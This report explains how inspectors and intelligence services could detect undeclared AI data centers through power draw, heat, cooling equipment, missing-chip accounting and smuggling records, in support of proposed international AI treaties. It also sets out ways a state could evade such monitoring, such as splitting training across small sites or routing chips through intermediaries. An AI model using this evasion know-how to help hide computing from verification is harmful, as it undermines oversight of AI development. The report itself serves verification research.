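# Finding an undeclared AI data center by its power, heat, construction and deliveries

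## Who would look for an undeclared AI data center, and what there is to find

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025) defines a data center as a facility that houses and runs large computer systems. An AI data center holds mostly specialized chips for training and running AI models, and the largest now need as much electricity as a big city. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, is the source of much of what the public knows about these sites. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity for computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

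An undeclared data center is one whose owner keeps its existence, size or use secret from people who are entitled to know or are trying to find out. Most public evidence on how visible data centers are comes from sites whose owners made little effort to hide them. That evidence helps show what a searcher should look for, but it is a weaker guide to what a determined owner could hide.

### Why frontier AI needs many chips in one place

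Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Training one means running a single calculation across a great many chips that constantly exchange results, so builders pack the chips tightly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an Nvidia rack, a little over two meters tall, that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

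Sites hold chips of different makes and ages, so analysts need a common unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The unit also works for other companies' chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, although its chips appear to be Huawei's.

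Several companies have trained models over the internet on computers in scattered places, and a secret project of that kind would have no large building to find. But according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, the largest such models used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4, and many proposals for monitoring AI depend on that gap staying wide. Splitting a project among a few big sites is more practical. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run of 10 gigawatts (10,000 MW) across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. An even split would still leave more than 800 MW at each site, so it would do little to hide the project. Splitting would do more to hide a smaller project. Spread over a dozen sites, 600 MW comes to 50 MW each, and Epoch AI finds sites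 below 100 MW harder to track.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that computing power is the easiest of AI's ingredients to monitor. It is physical and measurable, and only a few companies have large amounts of it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

### Who searches, and why

One reason to search would be to check compliance with an international agreement limiting AI development, though such agreements exist only as proposals so far. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name two violations that states would need to detect, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs, the second of which may take place in known data centers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly say that inspectors would have to check that declared computing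 is what the operator claims and that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

The search for hidden sites may be the weakest part of any such scheme. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect it to be the first of an agreement's monitoring tasks to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. They reason that the other tasks, tracking newly made chips and watching those already under monitoring, concern chips that inspectors already know of. If the search fails, inspectors will be watching only the computing that states choose to show them. The stakes of a discovery could also be high. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits aims at artificial superintelligence.

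States would not have to rely on inspectors alone. Arms control has long allowed for national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and interception), which need no permission from the state they observe. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. Some treaties forbid the parties to interfere with these means or to conceal things from them. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. An AI agreement among many states would therefore have no precedent among these treaties for either kind of clause. Without such clauses, a state might break no rule by building a roof over its cooling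 equipment.

The other reason to search is deterrence, which requires no agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state making a bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its first step is espionage, since a state cannot threaten a site it has not located. They write that undeclared data centers "can be easily detected via satellite imagery", but they say this in a passage on chip smuggling and do not estimate how small or well hidden a site could be. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident, and do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to conceal them.

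Deterrence of this kind has begun to enter policy debate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the United States to develop a way to track the inputs to human-level AI and to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from building such AI. Data centers are also already targets in war. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with that attack and argues that such sites are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable.

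Picking the wrong building is a much more serious mistake for a state that carries out sabotage, because it will have attacked somebody's factory, than for a treaty inspectorate, which will have wasted a visit. The inspectorate can also ask to be let in. An intelligence service usually cannot, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to lead to some inspections too.

Outside analysts also search, using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. The main example is Epoch AI, whose *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is uncataloged rather than hidden, because the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and puts larger sites first.

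### The parts of a data center, from the grid inward

Power arrives on a high-voltage line and enters a substation, a yard of transformers and switches that lowers the voltage to a level the site can use. From above, an American substation usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. Epoch AI notes that in China a plain rectangular building often covers the yard, and only the cables coming out identify it as a substation. Some data centers also have on-site generation, which is power made at or beside the data center, with little or none of it passing through the public grid. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, planned to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later, and Epoch AI expects almost every site to get a grid connection eventually.

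The backup generators stand next to the buildings and take over when the main power supply fails. They usually burn diesel and look like rows of rectangular units, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. Plans for one of Anthropic's data centers included 238 generators.

The server halls matter most, but nobody outside can see them. Wiseman (2026), an introduction for policymakers, describes data centers as warehouses full of servers, with distribution units that control the flow of power to the servers and the cooling equipment. In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and picks up their heat, then passes it to water that carries it out of the hall. Outside, an air-cooled chiller or a cooling tower commonly releases the heat into the air. The chiller works like a refrigerator with fans that pull air over its coils, while the tower lets some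 of the water evaporate. Both are bulky, and they stand around the buildings or on the roof because there is too much heat to blow out through the walls.

One exception is Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less workable as chips draw more power in less space.

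The last component is the fiber-optic cable that connects the servers to the outside world. It is thin and generally runs underground, so satellites can see little of it. Nearly everything a satellite can see is therefore power and cooling equipment, which searchers use to judge what the halls contain.

### How searchers measure a site

Analysts describe the size of a data center in megawatts, which can refer to several different quantities. IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. Facility power is all the electricity a site draws, including overhead such as cooling and conversion losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1.2 means that overhead equals 20% of IT power. Engineers normally calculate PUE from energy use over a period such as a year. Epoch AI mostly uses a peak version, which divides the most a site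 can draw by the most its computers can draw. It assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

A load is anything that draws electricity from a grid, or the amount it draws. The load factor is the average power a site draws divided by the maximum it can draw. A site with 100 MW of IT power, a PUE of 1.3 and a load factor of 0.7 can draw 130 MW but averages 91 MW. Someone who compared its electricity bill with a satellite estimate of its capacity, without allowing for the load factor, would think one of them was wrong. These values are typical. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3, and such sites typically average 60% to 80% of capacity.

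### What a state might hide

A state can hide that a site exists, how large it is, or what it computes. Hiding size may be the least elaborate of these, since it only takes an honest-looking declaration that understates it. Satellite images can expose some false or outdated accounts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared commercial announcements with activity on the ground, found inconsistencies, and concluded that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits and company publications alone.

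Determining what a site computes is a different problem from finding it. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and the cooling equipment outside would look the same. Epoch AI often does not know who is using the chips, even at sites it has measured closely. Baker and colleagues consider security features on the chips, measuring devices attached to them, and interviews with staff, but most of these methods depend on someone having already found the building. What follows covers whether a site exists and how large it is.

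### Noticing a site and knowing what it is

Detection means noticing that a site is unusual, while identification means showing that it is an AI data center. An analyst who finds a steady load of 100 MW with no obvious explanation has detected a site but not identified it. That much power could run tens of thousands of H100 chips; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives roughly 130 MW for 100,000 of them. It could also run an aluminum smelter, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine, where computers earn digital currency by performing calculations.

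Loads like this are common enough to be a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. The smelter in Bahrain needs 1,600 MW. In its *Large Loads FAQ*, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, groups data centers with cryptocurrency mines, oil-field loads and hydrogen plants as the new large loads that grid planners have to deal with.

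Heat has the same limitation. Thermal infrared imaging records the heat that surfaces radiate, by day or night. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that an image from the satellite company SatVu showed which of the mine's rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active. An AI data center has all of those parts too, so their heat doesn't distinguish it from a cryptocurrency mine.

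We can judge a detection method by its miss rate, the share of targets it overlooks, and its false-alarm rate, the share of other sites it flags. It is easy to lower either rate by letting the other rise. For example, flagging every building with a chiller would miss few AI data centers but would also flag many hospitals and hotels.

A search starts by calculating how much power, heat and space the suspected site would need, and checking whether enough chips are missing to fill it. Searchers then look for construction and cooling equipment in satellite images, use heat readings to tell whether a site is running, and trace its power supply. If no single site stands out, national energy statistics may show residual demand, the electricity left over after subtracting all known uses from the total supplied. Those statistics may be false, so searchers can check them against night-time lights,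 satellite measurements of artificial light that researchers use as a stand-in for economic activity or electricity use. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines need a closer look because their known electricity use could hide computing, and small, underground, off-grid and underwater sites need their own search methods. Past discoveries of covert nuclear sites show how similar searches have gone in practice. Searchers can judge how much it means to have found nothing only after considering all of this.

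## Working out how much power, heat and space to look for

Proposed limits on AI training usually count the operations (additions and multiplications) that chips perform to train a model. Someone searching satellite images or grid records needs that limit converted to megawatts, tonnes of water and square meters of floor. The conversion is mostly multiplication, but published power figures for 100,000 H100s range from about 70 MW to 150 MW because writers include different amounts of the equipment between the chip and the power line.

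### From chips to megawatts

The basic formula is:

facility power = number of chips × power per chip, including servers and network × PUE

According to Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the processors, network cards and power supplies in its server add about 575 watts per chip, for a total of 1,275 watts. They estimate that switches, storage and other equipment outside the servers add roughly another 10%. Epoch AI allows 14% for that equipment, which brings the total to about 1,450 watts of IT power per H100.

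Published figures differ because they count different equipment. The 70 MW figure covers only the 100,000 chips. Adding the servers gives 127.5 MW, which is commonly rounded to 130 MW. Adding the network and storage gives 140 to 145 MW, which Patel and Nishball round up to 150 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses 70 MW for the chips alone and 150 MW for the whole cluster, with 200 MW as a high estimate for a cluster of newer, denser chips.

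All these figures leave out cooling and conversion losses. The last column of the table adds them, using 1,450 watts per chip and PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4.

| H100s | Chips alone | With servers | All IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1.3 MW | 1.5 MW | 1.7–2.0 MW |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 13 MW | 15 MW | 17–20 MW |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 128 MW | 145 MW | 174–203 MW |

The true PUE could fall outside that range. Epoch AI notes that Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while a survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found an average of 1.44 at sites of 30 MW or more. At those values, 100,000 H100s would need 158 to 209 MW.

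An estimate of a data center's power demand can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 MW, which is less than the servers alone would draw at full power if they held H100s. A searcher who took 10 MW as the demand on the grid would look for a substation about half the right size. Taking the chips' rated power as the site's demand leads to a larger error. Epoch AI estimates that a site using Nvidia's newer GB200 systems needs 2.44 times the rated power of its chips, and for H100s the multiple is between 2.5 and 2.9.

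Estimates for real sites are close to the formula. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page gives estimates of 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power for the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, or about 1,230 watts per H100-equivalent. This is somewhat below the formula's 1,450 watts, as expected for a site that mixes H100s with more efficient chips.

### From a limit on training to a number of chips

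An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI training. Real training runs achieve only part of this, because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break down. Patel and Nishball put the share achieved, known as utilization, at up to 40% in very large runs. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. In 29 days they reach 10^26 operations, which is around the size of recent frontier training runs according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. A thousand H100s reach 10^24 in the same time.

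Training with 8-bit numbers is faster because the H100's peak speed doubles while utilization falls only to about 35%. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 17 days. A treaty that counted only 16-bit operations would leave an obvious loophole. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) closes it by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

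That draft has the lowest limits of the main proposals. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring above 10^22. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10^23. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would stop runs above 10^27 and require registration above 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten list two more proposals. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, has the same two training limits as Aguirre's but requires a license at the lower one. A proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues bans runs above 10^25.

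| Operations | Where the figure comes from | To finish in a month | To finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in Scher and colleagues | 1,000 H100s, 2 MW | 80 H100s, 0.15 MW |
| 10^25 | Ban in Al Ramiah and colleagues; registration or licensing in Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 H100s, 20 MW | 800 H100s, 1.5 MW |
| 10^26 | Recent frontier training runs | 100,000 H100s, 200 MW | 8,000 H100s, 15 MW |
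| 10^27 | Ban in Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* | 1 million H100s, 2,000 MW | 80,000 H100s, 150 MW |

The megawatts in this table are rounded facility power. The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000, and so do the sizes of the sites that could break them. A 2 MW site uses about as much electricity as 1,600 American homes, while only a handful of known data centers have the computing power of a million H100s. The strictest ban would also cover familiar models such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform that many in roughly four months.

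A limit on total operations does not determine the size of the site, because an owner can use fewer chips and wait longer. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to Patel and Nishball. A state evading a treaty might accept a year or more, although its model would fall behind in the meantime. The searcher has to assume a longest plausible training run, and that assumption changes the size of site to look for more than any uncertainty about PUE does.

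A cap on speed avoids this problem. Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^20 operations a second for running AI models, the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path* proposes 10^19, or about 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s need around 30 kilowatts, so nobody would expect to find them by their power use. The limit is meant to slow cheating, since 16 chips at 40% utilization would take five years to perform 10^24 operations.

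The final training run is only part of the work of making a model. Ostrovsky reports estimates that it used less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A hidden project that had to run its own experiments might therefore need several times the computing in the table, though one that copied published methods could skip much of that experimentation.

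Splitting the work among several data centers reduces the power each one draws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers, and suggests that a state would accept the lost efficiency even if it made the run 30% more expensive. It gives about 6 MW for the 5,000 chips at each site. With the rest of the overhead included, each site would draw 9 to 10 MW.

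### Heat, water, floor space and annual electricity

Nearly all the power that enters a data center leaves as heat, because computing does no lasting mechanical work and stores almost no energy, and the light that carries data out through the fiber contains negligible energy. A site drawing 100 MW therefore has to remove about 100 MW of heat. Doing this by warming air by 10°C would require moving about 8,300 cubic meters of air every second.

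Evaporative cooling needs less equipment but a great deal of water. Evaporating one kilogram of water at ordinary temperatures absorbs about 2.45 megajoules, and 100 MW of heat amounts to 8.64 million megajoules a day. Removing all of that heat by evaporation would take about 3,500 tonnes of water a day, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. Cooling 100,000 H100s at full power this way would take between 6,000 and 7,000 tonnes a day. Actual consumption varies because a cooling tower also removes some heat by warming the air, and operators have to drain and replace some of the water before minerals build up.

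A searcher should not rely on finding this water use. Air-cooled chillers recirculate most of their water, so a site that uses them may need very little. Even a site that uses a lot of water would be hard to see in the statistics for a farming region. 3,500 tonnes is a little under a million US gallons, and Epoch AI estimates that American agriculture uses 100 billion gallons a day. A third cooling method is to run river water or seawater through the site and return it warm. Removing 100 MW of heat with a 10°C rise takes about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second. The water is not used up, but the site needs a large intake and outlet.

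Floor space is a weaker clue than heat or power. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing an analysis by Joshua Clymer, estimate that a 10 MW facility takes up roughly 2,000 square meters. If size grows in proportion to power, a 100 MW facility would need 20,000 square meters, or about three soccer fields. The racks for 100 MW of IT power would cover only 500 square meters of that, assuming each rack draws 100 kilowatts and takes up half a square meter. The rest of the building goes to aisles, power conversion and pumps. An owner short of space could probably shrink these areas, though the sources give no firm lower limit.

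The size of a commercial site is a poor guide to how much land a hidden data center would need. OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene occupies 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers), but Epoch AI estimates that each of its buildings can draw about 147 MW. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that no single data center building had room for a new deployment of 150 MW of IT power.

Comparing a suspected site with utility bills or national statistics requires an estimate of its annual electricity use. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts average use at 50% to 60% of rated power for ordinary cloud computing and above 80% for AI training, so a secret training site would probably use more of its rated power than most data centers do. At a load factor of 80%, 100,000 H100s would use 1.2 to 1.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, as much as 110,000 to 130,000 American homes. Patel and Nishball give 1.59 TWh for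 the same number of chips, equivalent to a steady 181 MW, which assumes the site runs close to full power all year. Operators can lower both peak power and annual use by capping the power of each chip, but this slows training.

### The same computing needs less power every year

All the figures so far are for the H100, which Nvidia has since replaced with more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page shows the effect of greater efficiency at one Nebraska campus, which had an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, so computing would grow 4.5-fold while power grew by two-thirds.

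The change is clearer building by building, because Epoch AI puts each one at 79 MW of IT power. The first, which opened in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the fifth would hold about 401,000. 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need almost 200 MW in the first building but only about 20 MW in the fifth. The projection is uncertain, since the land for the last two buildings was still empty in May 2026. The first building is also less efficient than a site full of H100s, so the gain over such a site would be smaller.

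Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a more general and slower estimate, in which the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same rate. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page assumes 26% a year for future systems, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 34% for the leading machines, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites about 60%. After five years, computing that now takes 200 MW would take 63 MW at 26% a year, 37 MW at 40%, and 19 MW at 60%.

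The growth of the largest sites offers a rough check on the estimate that efficiency improves by 40% a year. Computing at the largest site has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power has doubled only every ten months since mid-2024. Together, these rates imply an efficiency gain of about 43% a year.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The table compares it with other sites using Epoch AI's estimates from the second half of 2026, except for Colossus 1, whose figures are from June.

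| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,500,000 | 830 watts |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 watts |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 watts |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 830 watts |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1,230 watts |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1,190 watts |
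| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2,100 watts |

Epoch AI lists Meta's Prometheus campus at 676 MW, which places it between the Abilene and Atlanta sites in power. With a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, Colossus 2 could draw about 1,500 to 1,750 MW in total. Later sites will be larger, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

A secret project trying to keep up with the frontier would need a bigger site each year, while one that only wanted to pass a fixed computing limit could use a smaller site each year. The site shrinks even faster if the concern is a fixed level of ability, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a rate of about threefold a year. Combined with hardware that improves by 40% a year, that would cut the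 power needed to reach a given ability about fourfold annually, from 200 MW to 11 MW in two years. Scher and colleagues allow for this by letting the head of their proposed technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without further approval.

These gains only help an owner who can get the new chips. At Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, each H100-equivalent takes about 2,100 watts of IT power, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that this figure will rise slightly as the site expands. A state limited to such chips would need 250 to 290 MW of facility power for 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than the same computing would have taken with H100s in 2024.

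## Counting missing chips and following deliveries of equipment

A searcher can calculate the most AI chips that hidden data centers could hold by subtracting the chips whose locations are known from the total that factories have made. This number of missing chips helps show how large a hidden site could be and which countries or companies to look at first, but it does not reveal where the site is.

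The method suits chips because so few companies make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (fast memory packaged with the processor) that the chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide.

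Nuclear inspectors already account for uranium and plutonium in a similar way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts by measurement. Baker also found that a system designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programs involved all ended or were discovered before they produced a weapon. Accurate accounts of declared chips could likewise miss an undeclared data center.

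### From chips made to chips missing

Koopmanschap and Barten work through the count with Epoch AI's data, which run to the end of 2025.

| Stage of the count | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made and sold | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million |
| Other buyers, some known and some not | 3.36 million |
| In data centers that Epoch AI has mapped | about 3 million (15%) |

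The second, third and fourth rows add up to the first, and the last row overlaps with them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify the owners of many of the 4.5 million chips in the third and fourth rows. That would leave roughly a million chips with unknown owners, which is their approximate upper limit for the largest hidden cluster.

A worldwide limit of a million chips rules out very little, because a million H100s would need about 2,000 MW, more than any known site draws. The million is also a count of chips rather than H100-equivalents, so it could represent more computing power than a million H100s. The figures Epoch AI uses for smuggling cases imply that one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s. The same subtraction would be more useful for a single country with few chips, where the remainder might be too small to fill a suspected site.

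### Why an unknown owner is weak evidence of a hidden site

Most chips without a known owner probably belong to ordinary buyers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of major purchases. These sources cover the biggest buyers well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A smaller cloud company that buys a few thousand chips may never make the news, so its chips are counted as "Other" even though it isn't hiding them.

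Chips in transit also add to the remainder. Epoch AI counts most chips when their maker records the sale, often on delivery to a company that assembles servers. The finished servers then have to reach the buyer, and installing them can take weeks or months more. This delay matters because recent sales make up so much of the total. The world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was less than a year old. If sales double every nine months, the last quarter accounts for about a third of the year's sales, or more than a fifth of the whole stock. That stock was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so a delay of one month would leave about 1.5 million of them sold but not yet running.

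Sales figures are also uncertain because chip companies do not consistently publish them. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's chips. Errors for different makers partly cancel in the total, but an error of only 5% in the total is still a million chips, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten's entire remainder.

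All of this makes the remainder look more suspicious than it is. However, a chip with a known owner does not necessarily have a known location. Epoch AI's ownership data do not record where chips are, and more than 12 million of the chips with a known owner are outside the sites it had mapped. (Its more recent coverage figure of 46% is a share of computing capacity in operation, so it is not directly comparable with the 15% in the table.) A large cloud company, or a state working through one, could put 100,000 of its chips in a secret building without changing the ownership figures. The limit of a million chips therefore holds only if every known owner can show where its chips are. A treaty could require owners to do so, but an intelligence service working alone would have to locate the chips itself.

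Coverage is worst for China, where a searcher might most want it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its charts of AI computing capacity as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI also leaves smuggled chips out of its total for China. Since the world total counts chips when they are sold, it presumably includes the smuggled ones under their first buyer or in the "Other" category.

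The count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Those three months of shipments from one supplier nearly equal the whole unexplained remainder. If the total stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be around 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and an unexplained share of 5% would be about 2.5 million.

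Rapid growth would help inspectors once they began tracking every new chip from the factory, because the hidden stock could no longer grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then have to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement began. The hidden chips would also become outdated for frontier training. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. Old chips would still be enough for someone who only wanted to exceed a fixed limit on training.

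### What smuggling shows about missing chips

The best evidence on chips diverted from their recorded destinations comes from China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022, and investigators have spent years tracing chips smuggled in. These chips are not necessarily in hidden data centers, since selling them is legal within China and a company there can advertise a site full of them. But smuggling shows how many chips can move without their makers' knowledge, and how much a table of chip owners can miss.

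In *Covert Compute*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes. First, Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted chips directly. Kondi found at least 56, worth $1.7 million, in records from July 2025 to January 2026. Second, traders sent chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, in 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. The third route runs through companies with obscure ownership. Kondi examined Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that press reports describe as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. She found that some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

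The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, and much of that hardware may be where it should be. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 are the suspicious part. They would equal about 111,000 H100s, more than the leading data centers of mid-2024 contained. They could have gone to China, or some could have been in storage or awaiting installation. Even when the accounting method is applied to a single company, a gap in the count isn't enough to determine where the chips went. US and Singaporean authorities were examining the company, according to Tom's Hardware.

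The other two routes involve very few chips. At the average price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would contain around 440 chips. Kondi says her findings almost certainly understate the volume. They are therefore better evidence of the routes chips take than of the number of chips moved.

Procurement records have a similar limit, because buyers who publish a tender are making little effort to hide. A search of tenders will therefore tend to miss the secret projects that matter most to the searcher. The contracts in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* include four A100 chips for a state telecommunications institute, bought through a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Buyers often placed the chips inside large orders for many products, which makes them harder to spot. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen,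 analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many notices named Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement channels. The suppliers' names may be more useful than the tenders themselves, because a secret project might use the same suppliers.

### Estimating the total

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

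Epoch AI reached it in two ways. It first listed indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate channels, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. It then assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public, with 25% as the middle value. That alone would raise the total to about 1.1 million, but some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI allowed for both possibilities and got a median of about 530,000.

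The second method estimates sales on the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, somewhere between about 200 and 12,000. Epoch AI added an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers and got a median of about 700,000. The final estimate combines the results of both methods, with more weight on the first.

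The estimate depends most on the rate of detection, which is a guess based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the alleged computing power, so the estimate would fall considerably if either turned out to be much smaller than alleged. One case involves Megaspeed, and the other involves a group of employees at the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware.

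Two earlier estimates are fairly close to Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS method.

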